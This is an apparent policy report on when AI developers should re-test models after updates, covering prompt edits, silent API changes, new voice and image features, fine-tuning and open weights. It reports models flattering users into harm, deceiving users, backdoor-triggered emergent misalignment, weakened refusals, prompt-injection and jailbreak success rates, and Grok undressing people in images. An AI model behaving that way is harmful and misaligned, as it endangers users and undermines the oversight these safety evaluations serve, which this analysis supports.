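A test for dangerous capabilities would not have caught any of this. GPT-4o would still have encouraged someone to starve even if the update had left its knowledge of pathogens and its hacking skill unchanged. Even if OpenAI could carry over GPT-4o's capability ratings, the update needed its own behaviour tests, as a new agent product does. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model deceived users, which is at least consistent with the company's promise to block launches over behaviour.

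### Operator's move to o3

On May 23, 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in its Operator product with one based on o3. Developers who used the model through the API stayed on the GPT-4o version. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI compared the two versions on many of the tests it had run in January.

| Test | GPT-4o version | o3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to common jailbreaks | 37% | 97% |
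| Refusing to carry out illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refusing tasks it should accept (lower is better) | 30% | 13% |
| Asking the user to confirm important actions | 92% | 94% |
| Falling for prompt injections, without the monitor (lower is better) | 23% | 20% |

OpenAI also checked nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found that the remaining risk was low. It left the separate prompt-injection monitor unchanged. Since the monitor examines the screen, its old detection rate may still have been roughly accurate, although a different model can visit different pages and make different mistakes.

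For severe risks, OpenAI relied mainly on o3's earlier results. In April, the *o3 and o4-mini system card* had rated o3 below High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied the same ratings to Operator's new version, arguing that it had little additional training and no terminal. It then confirmed that this version did worse than o3 on biology tests. This partial check supports the biology rating well, but the addendum contains no similar check for cybersecurity, where OpenAI relied on the argument that the model had no terminal.

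A swap like this changes the baseline for assessing capabilities. The old Operator's Low rating in cybersecurity was no longer relevant, because the new model had o3's coding ability. OpenAI was sensible to use o3 as the baseline for capabilities and keep the old Operator as the baseline for the product's behaviour.

The comparison had gaps. OpenAI had rated the old Operator as Medium for persuasion, but its revised framework no longer covered persuasion, so the new version had no rating to compare. OpenAI also couldn't run its newer personal-data tests on the old version, because its testing infrastructure had changed too much in four months. A developer that expects to replace a model should run any new test on the old version while it still can.

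### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* notes that the release drew criticism and that the model scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified.

Critics objected that without a system card for GPT-4.1, outsiders couldn't see what OpenAI had tested. In a post on X in May, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. This is a reasonable argument about the maximum capability of the company's models, because if o3 is below a threshold and GPT-4.1 is weaker in every relevant area, GPT-4.1 is probably below it too.

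But the argument doesn't cover safeguards or behaviour, which can get worse in a less capable model. It also doesn't help customers moving from GPT-4o, for whom GPT-4.1 was a large step up in coding. Some results were available when OpenAI brought the model to ChatGPT in May, including a score of 0.71, reported by VentureBeat, on a test of whether the model follows the system's instructions when a user's instructions conflict with them. Such scores are useful, but they don't replace a published explanation of why the older assessments still apply.

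The word "frontier" is also too unclear to decide which models get a card. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in the technical paper released with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours without explanation.

### Prompt edits and serving faults

A developer can change a model's behaviour without training it, most easily by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. A rule that requires an assessment only after training would miss all three. A rule that relies on staff to report their own changes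 would also miss those that an employee makes without permission.

Well-meant prompt edits can also make a model perform worse. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic told its Claude Code agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

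Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two other causes of that spring's complaints. In March, the company had reduced the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program seem frozen. A few weeks later, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The model's weights did not change, and the API was unaffected. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also adds a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

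A model's output sometimes changes by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Another corrupted the output of three models. The third was a compiler bug that affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) dates the earliest problems with Sonnet 4 to August 5, a month before the company fixed them.

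Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's explanation of why it took so long to identify the problems. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised to make its tests more sensitive and run them in more places.

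Faults like these usually make a model less capable, so they are a weak reason to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities but a better reason to check the safeguards, which depend on the same servers and software. They can also spoil an assessment, since a tester who reaches a faulty server will underestimate the model.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Researchers have developed ways to detect silent model changes without the developer's help, but it can be hard to decide which changes count as silent. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, and treats this as a change without a new version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the study behind that finding compared explicitly different versions.

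Their own method, logprob tracking, sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary a little between requests, so the method averages them over two sets of requests and measures the difference between the averages. It then shuffles the requests between the sets many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large.

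The researchers tested logprob tracking on 290 versions of five small models, altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and a statistical comparison of longer answers scored 0.670. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 with logprob tracking, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the comparison of longer answers.

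The team then monitored 189 API endpoints (particular models at particular providers) for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, where users can compare the endpoint with the original model. It found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is modest evidence that dated versions stay the same. Two providers declined to give details of the suspected changes, and two others didn't reply. The method works only where a provider reveals log probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace did.

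Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. Their method, B3IT, looks for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. A model picks a token with a probability proportional to

e^(z/T)

where z is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Suppose two tokens both score 5, so the model picks each half the time, and an update lowers one score to 4.95. At a temperature of 1, the odds hardly change, because e^0.05 is about 1.05. At 0.01, they become e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the model almost always picks the same token. A tiny change in the weights is now easy to see.

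B3IT needs few requests, but more than one prompt. If a tester samples a tied prompt three times, an unchanged model will give the same token every time in a quarter of cases, which looks like a change. The researchers therefore use five prompts, which reduces the chance of this happening on all of them to about 1 in 1,000. At $2.20 a year, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale, while the next best method of its kind scored 0.61 at that cost. B3IT still scored 0.87 when the only change to the model was a single step of fine-tuning.

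In 23 days of daily checks, B3IT found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. The changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one. A customer who had tested only the smaller model would have had no test results for its replacement.

Other methods compare whole answers. *You've Changed* (2025) uses features such as word count and the share of long words. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the distribution of the answers. It detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. When the system flagged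 a change at the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

The Parasail case illustrates that these methods can detect a change but can't tell whether it is dangerous, since a replacement machine and a dangerous fine-tune can trigger the same alarm. The methods also work best when a change affects every request. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that secretly send only some requests to a cheaper model. With 200 requests, other methods that tolerated the same range of legitimate settings had no power to detect a substitution rate of 10%.

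An alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to run a partial check. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends that customers treat every model update like a new version of other software they depend on, and block it until it passes their own tests. Contracts can hinder outside audits, though. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

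### How developers documented their 2026 updates

The amount of documentation for an update in 2026 depended on whether the developer presented it as a new model.

| Change | What the developer published |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full system card of more than 200 pages, with comparisons to earlier Opus models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card with changes in refusals and safety since Gemini 3 Pro |
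| GPT-5.6 update in August | Results of capability and safety tests |
| New snapshots behind chat-latest | Short changelog entries |
| Claude Code's prompt and effort settings | A notice in the product about reasoning effort, then a full explanation after complaints |

Google's comparison with the previous version helps readers decide whether an update matters, because they can quickly see which results changed. With a full card, readers don't have to consult an older document or guess which of its findings the developer carried over. The changelog entries for chat-latest give the date of the change, but outsiders can hardly tell from them which safety tests apply to the new snapshot.

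Release notes can still contain useful information. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, it said the model incorporated the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised model. A reader would know from this that an older general-purpose model was a poor baseline for cybersecurity and that Codex's results were more relevant.

Abraham and Bucknall propose different responses to different kinds of change. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full new assessment. A measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a classifier, a tool or the computing budget, would require an entry in a public log within a fixed time.

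Under this proposal, xAI would have had to log its edits to Grok's prompt, and Anthropic would have had to log Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, both of which take little work. The GPT-4o update would probably have counted as drift, but only if the test prompts gave the model a chance to flatter someone. The logging rule would not have covered Anthropic's serving faults because nobody knew about them, and only regular monitoring could have caught them. The proposal's numerical thresholds are only illustrations. A developer could also tune a model to the fixed test prompts while its behaviour on other prompts drifted, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set.

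## Adding voice, images and video

Adding a new modality, such as sound or images, can increase the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks track, for instance by letting a model diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. It can also create harms that most frameworks leave out, such as copied voices, sexual images of real people and emotional dependence on a chatbot.

OpenAI and Google have mostly carried over earlier results for the tracked risks and focused their new tests on the other harms. But in April 2026, OpenAI found that some pictures from a new image model were accurate enough that they might help a novice make dangerous substances.

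### Turning text tests into speech

GPT-4o processes text, sound and images in a single neural network. When OpenAI was preparing to release the model's voice feature in 2024, most available safety tests existed only as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company converted these tests to audio with a text-to-speech program, fed the recordings to the model and usually graded only the words of its spoken answers. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 95% of cases in text and 93% in audio. It avoided unnecessary refusals in 81% of cases in text and 82% in audio. The refusals it had learned in text therefore seemed to carry over to speech.

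Converting text tests to speech let OpenAI reuse years of tests, but the company acknowledged several limits. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, and a mistake could come from the speech program instead of the model. Synthetic speech also lacks much of what occurs in real use, such as varied intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. A transcript of the model's spoken answer leaves out sound effects and changes of voice.

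At least one of these limits affected safety. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the model's safeguards became less reliable with poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions. The 93% figure came from converted recordings without such problems, so it may be too high for someone talking to a phone on a busy street.

The severe-risk tests relied much more on text. OpenAI then tracked four areas of severe risk, and it used audio to test only one of them, persuasion. It rated the risk from GPT-4o's text as borderline Medium, because the model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons. It rated the risk from voice as Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. A week later, the effect had almost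 disappeared.

The text and voice studies don't establish that speech made GPT-4o less persuasive, because the text study measured opinions on political topics while the voice study measured hypothetical party preferences. Each study also had its own human comparison. To isolate the effect of the voice, OpenAI would have needed to have one group read a script and another hear GPT-4o speak it.

Voice also needed tests that had no equivalent in text. In rare cases, GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a classifier that cuts off any other voice. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices, which raised the rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%.

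OpenAI had no comparable measurement for emotional reliance. It reported that some early testers seemed to form a bond with the model, using phrases such as "This is our last day together", and called for further study. Two years later, it was testing for emotional reliance.

### Image generation without new severe-risk tests

In March 2025, OpenAI let GPT-4o create and edit images. A footnote in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states, without giving a reason, that the launch didn't trigger any Preparedness evaluations beyond the original ones for GPT-4o.

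The original severe-risk tests had covered text and, for persuasion, speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o model card*, a short companion to the system card, describes image capabilities as out of scope. The carried-over results therefore provided little information about what a user could do with GPT-4o's pictures. This was true even though OpenAI had described GPT-4o in 2024 as a model that could produce images, and so could have argued that the launch mainly gave users access to something the model could already do.

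The decision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's framework at the time, in which it promised to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. OpenAI described the new image generator as significantly more capable than its predecessors and warned that, without safeguards, it could provide schematics for making weapons. OpenAI also still tracked persuasion as a risk, and a photorealistic picture might make a false story more convincing. A short test for both weapons and persuasion risks would have been a sensible precaution.

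OpenAI did much more work on content that breaks its rules, such as sexual deepfakes and violent images. It collected prompts from outside testers, generated thousands more automatically and added others based on realistic use. It then measured how often the system avoided producing unsafe images and how often it allowed harmless requests. The filters in these tests check prompts and finished images, and the chat model can refuse a request before image generation begins.

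| Source of prompts | Unsafe images avoided, filters only | Unsafe images avoided, with chat refusals | Harmless requests allowed, filters only | Harmless requests allowed, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated generation | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The chat model's refusals added little protection and blocked many harmless requests in the two adversarial sets. Most of the measured protection came from the filters, so a new product with different filters would need its own tests.

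At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded pictures of photorealistic children, so it also built a classifier to recognise them. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the children but recognised only about 78% of the adults. OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

### Sora 2

Sora 2, a model that generates video with matching sound, came out on September 30, 2025. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework or any of its tracked risks. OpenAI may have thought a video generator couldn't plausibly reach a High threshold, which would put Sora 2 outside the framework's general rule. But the framework also covers every frontier model OpenAI releases, and OpenAI called Sora 2 its state-of-the-art video model. The card would have been clearer with a sentence explaining the omission.

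Sora 2's safeguards came partly from the first Sora, from GPT-4o's image generator and from DALL·E, an older image model. OpenAI tested the combination again on Sora 2. It ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, then checked whether the filters caught the resulting videos. The share of unsafe videos blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm, and was 98.4% for sexual content that used a person's likeness. This is a good way to test inherited safeguards because it runs the filters on the new model's actual output.

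At launch, OpenAI also admitted users by invitation, blocked videos of public figures and required the consent of anyone whose likeness appeared through its "cameo" feature. Users couldn't upload videos or photorealistic pictures of people.

OpenAI later relaxed the last of these restrictions. SecurityBrief UK reports that users would be able to make videos from photographs of family and friends if they attested that they had those people's consent. OpenAI would moderate these videos more strictly than those made with the consent feature. The change removed a protection that the original launch had relied on, so the safeguards needed another test. By April 26, 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn Sora.

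### Pictures that could help a novice

OpenAI took tracked risks more seriously when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The model could produce dense text and detailed infographics, and a "thinking" mode let it search the web before drawing. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the model, testers asked for pictures that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and a bioweapons expert judged a limited number of the results accurate enough to potentially help.

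OpenAI therefore applied safeguards as if the model were rated High in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and tested the monitor that enforces it on 772 pictures. The monitor did about as well as the monitors for text.

For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, instead of testing the model, OpenAI argued that an image model can't write and run code in a way that would enable large-scale attacks or automate research. By September, it no longer relied on this argument for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company adapted its text tests in biology and cybersecurity by telling the model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and a final answer. Graders marked only the answer.

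Both models in the Images 2.5 series stayed below High in the two areas, but OpenAI kept the High safeguards for biology as a precaution. The precaution was wise because the adapted tests measure an image model's knowledge, while the expert review in April examined whether its pictures could be useful. A model could get a written question wrong by misspelling a word inside the picture, yet still draw a helpful diagram of the equipment. Developers assessing an image generator should use both the adapted tests and expert review.

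The ordinary safeguards also worked differently in the two modes of Images 2.0. Hostile prompts produced rule-breaking pictures in 22.0% of attempts in the standard mode and 6.7% in the thinking mode. The filters then caught 96.1% of those pictures in the standard mode but only 87.5% in the thinking mode. The final share of unsafe pictures was nearly the same:

22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%

6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

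OpenAI's filters were less effective in the thinking mode, but this mode also produced fewer bad pictures before filtering. OpenAI found both differences because it tested the filters in each mode and also measured how many bad pictures each mode produced without them.

### Photographs as input

A model that accepts images could help someone who lacks the training to describe what they see. For example, a novice whose cell culture has failed may not know which details matter, but can give the model a photograph of it.

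In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could sometimes identify a protein's family from a picture of its structure or interpret contamination in a bacterial culture. But it often misread scientific terms and DNA sequences, and it made frequent errors with multi-panel figures. OpenAI's biology tests for the Preparedness Framework used text.

That weakness is a poor guide to newer models. By April 2025, o3 and o4-mini could crop and transform an image while reasoning about it (OpenAI, 2025), which lets them enlarge a blurred label or examine one panel at a time. This tool addresses some of the errors that limited GPT-4o, so a developer that adds it to an older model shouldn't assume that the old results on images still hold.

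OpenAI's tests have since included images. For example, the 350 virology questions it used for Deep Research and ChatGPT agent come from a set that combines text with pictures. A model may answer some questions in such a set from the text alone, so one overall score can't measure how much the pictures contribute to its results.

A better comparison would present each question with the photograph, with an expert's written description, with a novice's description, and with none of these. Suppose a model answered 50% correctly with the photograph, 55% with the expert's description and 30% with the novice's. A tester who compared only the photograph with the expert's description would conclude that image input adds nothing, although it would add 20 percentage points for a novice. The comparison with the novice's description is more relevant because several frameworks have thresholds for help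 to novices.

Images can also help users get around safeguards, so a developer needs to test requests that combine text with a picture, even if image input doesn't improve the model's knowledge of biology. OpenAI tested such requests for ChatGPT agent.

### Google's carried-over results

Google lists modality as a factor that may call for a full assessment of a later version, but for its image and voice models it has generally relied on tests of other Gemini models. Its arguments for doing so have varied in strength.

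Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) reports only that the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached none of the critical levels. It gives no argument for applying this result to a model that produces images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) does give an argument, which is that Google had assessed the more general Gemini 3.1 Pro and expected the image model to "perform similarly". This argument is weak if Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to a threshold, because a similar model could be slightly above it.

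Google made a stronger argument for a voice model a month later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports that the model is less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had stayed below the critical levels even in its most powerful reasoning mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) reports that the translation and transcription models have no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance relevant to severe risks. That wording closely follows the rule for later versions in Google's framework, so the company seems to apply the rule to speech models. The cards don't describe the assessments behind these findings.

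Video is less clear, because Google DeepMind's original *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026), which covers a model that creates and edits video, links to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report without stating a result for either model. Google held back Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in a video while it worked out how to offer it responsibly. Releasing that feature later would change access without requiring new training, but it would still call for tests of impersonation.

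Comparing general capability works fairly well for hacking or automated research, where a translation model is unlikely to outdo a much stronger reasoning model. It works less well for manipulation, which was one of the risks in Google's framework when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). A less intelligent model with a convincing voice might manipulate people more effectively than a text model. GPT-4o's Low rating for voice is some evidence against this, but GPT-4o is an older model.

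The comparison may also miss the problem that OpenAI found with infographics. Human judges rated Gemini 3 Pro Image highest on infographics, giving it 1,268 points to 1,087 for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1. Five months later, OpenAI's expert found potentially dangerous detail in that kind of picture. Text tests of Gemini 3 Pro could show that the model lacked the underlying knowledge, but not how much a clear diagram would help someone use the knowledge it had.

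### Voice models that delegate

OpenAI's GPT-Live voice models, released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that they send harder questions to another model, initially GPT-5.5, and keep talking while it works. The product can therefore be highly capable even if the voice model is weak.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) treats the voice models working alone separately from the work they delegate to another model. The Safety Advisory Group decided that the voice models could not plausibly reach High in any tracked area "when operating without delegation". For delegated work, OpenAI relied on the safeguards of the model doing the work and on new monitors that can end a dangerous call. It skipped the self-improvement tests because the voice models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. It also promised to reassess the cybersecurity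 safeguards before giving the voice models more tools.

This is a good example of a documented decision not to run a full assessment, since readers can see which conditions it depends on. Those conditions became relevant in September, when OpenAI offered GPT-Live-1 to outside developers, who can have it delegate actions to the models and tools they pair it with (OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026)). If a developer pairs the voice with an agent that lacks OpenAI's safeguards, there are no safeguards to inherit, even if OpenAI could argue that the tools belong to the other model.

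For the ChatGPT launch, OpenAI built new tests around the ways people use voice. Some used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and others used synthetic speech designed to cover difficult cases. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better.

| Subject | Real recordings, older model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, older model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
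|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The new model did better on emotional reliance with synthetic speech but worse with real recordings. The decline wasn't statistically significant, but OpenAI had built the real-recording test around cases that the older model handled poorly, which should have favoured the new one. OpenAI suggests that real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer. A developer that converted its text tests to speech, as OpenAI did in 2024, could easily miss such a decline. Tests for dangerous capabilities would also miss it, just as they would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

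### Grok's image editor

The most serious known failure of this kind involved harms that safety frameworks don't usually track. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have xAI's Grok edit pictures other people had posted, without the consent of the people in them. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

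In January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. The European Commission then began investigating X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

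One explanation is that xAI's framework did not require a new assessment when an image feature was added. METR had found no rule on timing in it. Such a requirement alone would not have helped much, because the framework concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and on loss of control. Even if xAI had repeated all the relevant tests before the launch, Grok could have passed them and still undressed people in images on request.

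The framework's scope was therefore the more basic problem, assuming a safety framework should cover such harms, though there is a reasonable case that it shouldn't. OpenAI's framework doesn't track sexual deepfakes either, yet the company tested for them before it launched GPT-4o's image generator and Sora 2. Adding every serious harm to a framework designed to prevent catastrophes could also distract the people responsible for that work. But a developer that keeps these harms out of its framework needs another release process that covers them and applies to new features.

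The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks, including illegal content and gender-based violence, at least once a year. They must also do this before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok. Unlike most triggers in developers' frameworks, this rule depends on how a new function could affect people on the platform, whether or not the model behind it has become more capable.

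## Fine-tuning access, released weights and specialist versions

A developer can let other people fine-tune its model by offering the training as a service or by releasing the weights. With a service, the customer uploads examples of prompts and good answers, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the new version through the API. The developer keeps the weights, so it can screen the examples, test the result, monitor requests and close the account. Once it has released the weights, it can do none of this. Anyone can train the model on anything, and the developer can't withdraw the copies if it later finds it misjudged the risk.

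OpenAI has used several of these controls. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it screened training data with its Moderation API and a system based on GPT-4. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-4o a year later, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on customers' fine-tuned versions and monitored their use.

The two routes also leave different safeguards in place. A hosted model has usually been trained to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers check its inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals without affecting the classifiers. Someone who downloads the weights gets a model trained to refuse, but not the classifiers.

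The classifiers can hide a problem with the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, compares variants with the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. In a test about evading biological screening, an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests, while every variant with production safeguards refused them, so testing only the finished product would not have revealed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests.

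### Weaker refusals and broader changes in behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used set of harmless instructions. The share of harmful test requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Training on deliberately harmful data had a much stronger effect, at trivial cost. Screening the training data may catch deliberate misuse, but it can't catch accidental weakening, because the data contains nothing objectionable.

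These results mainly concern the part of an assessment that covers safeguards. A capability rating can remain valid if the original testers used a version of the model that almost never refuses. But after any fine-tuning, testers need to check again that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice or praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

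The control experiments help in judging which customers' data is risky. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The assistant's apparent intentions in the examples therefore seem to have mattered more than the code itself. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have judged the model safe.

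Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports misaligned answers up to 40% of the time in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They also found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026. The rates depend heavily on the model, the data and the questions, so they are a poor guide to the rate any particular customer would see.

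The damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to answer insurance questions will probably test it only on insurance questions, and its answers to those may look fine. A partial check after fine-tuning should therefore include subjects far from the training data.

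### The gpt-oss assessment

Fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities as well as remove refusals. The most direct evidence of how much ability it can add comes from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, whose weights the company made available for anyone to download on August 5, 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists releasing weights as a possible reason for a new assessment.

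The ordinary tests put gpt-oss-120b below High in every tracked area. OpenAI recognised that this wasn't enough, because an attacker could train the model further. It therefore also asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They used OpenAI's training methods to make one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in hacking. Both versions generally scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other open models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and on most of the biology tests an existing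 open model scored at or near the same level. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. It added training data on debugging laboratory protocols, wrote a new protocol test whose answers weren't online, replaced an outdated virology test, tried stronger scaffolds and explained its assumptions about what an attacker could afford. Several of these changes could have raised the measured risk, so the review improved the assessment as well as its presentation. However, the reviewers didn't repeat the fine-tuning themselves.

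The test matched the access that users would have, but it had two weaknesses. The first was that a score below o3's was not far from the level at which OpenAI had begun to take precautions. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, though the agent did no better than earlier models on some of the same kinds of test.

The other weakness is that the result depends on the tools and methods of August 2025, while the weights will remain available for years. A developer that underestimates the risk of a hosted model can change its safeguards later, but it can't do this for released weights, so it has to leave a wider safety margin before release.

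The comparison with other open models changes in the opposite direction over time, because newer releases make gpt-oss matter less. The comparison is a fair way to estimate how much danger one release adds. But if developers use it repeatedly, it has the same flaw as Anthropic's off-cycle rule, because each release raises the baseline.

Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data can provide some protection that survives the release of its weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing subject. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, so connecting one to a search engine could undo much of the benefit.

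### Specialist versions for vetted users

OpenAI also fine-tunes its own models for professionals in biology and cybersecurity. It trains these versions to be better at dangerous subjects and to refuse less, then restricts who can use them.

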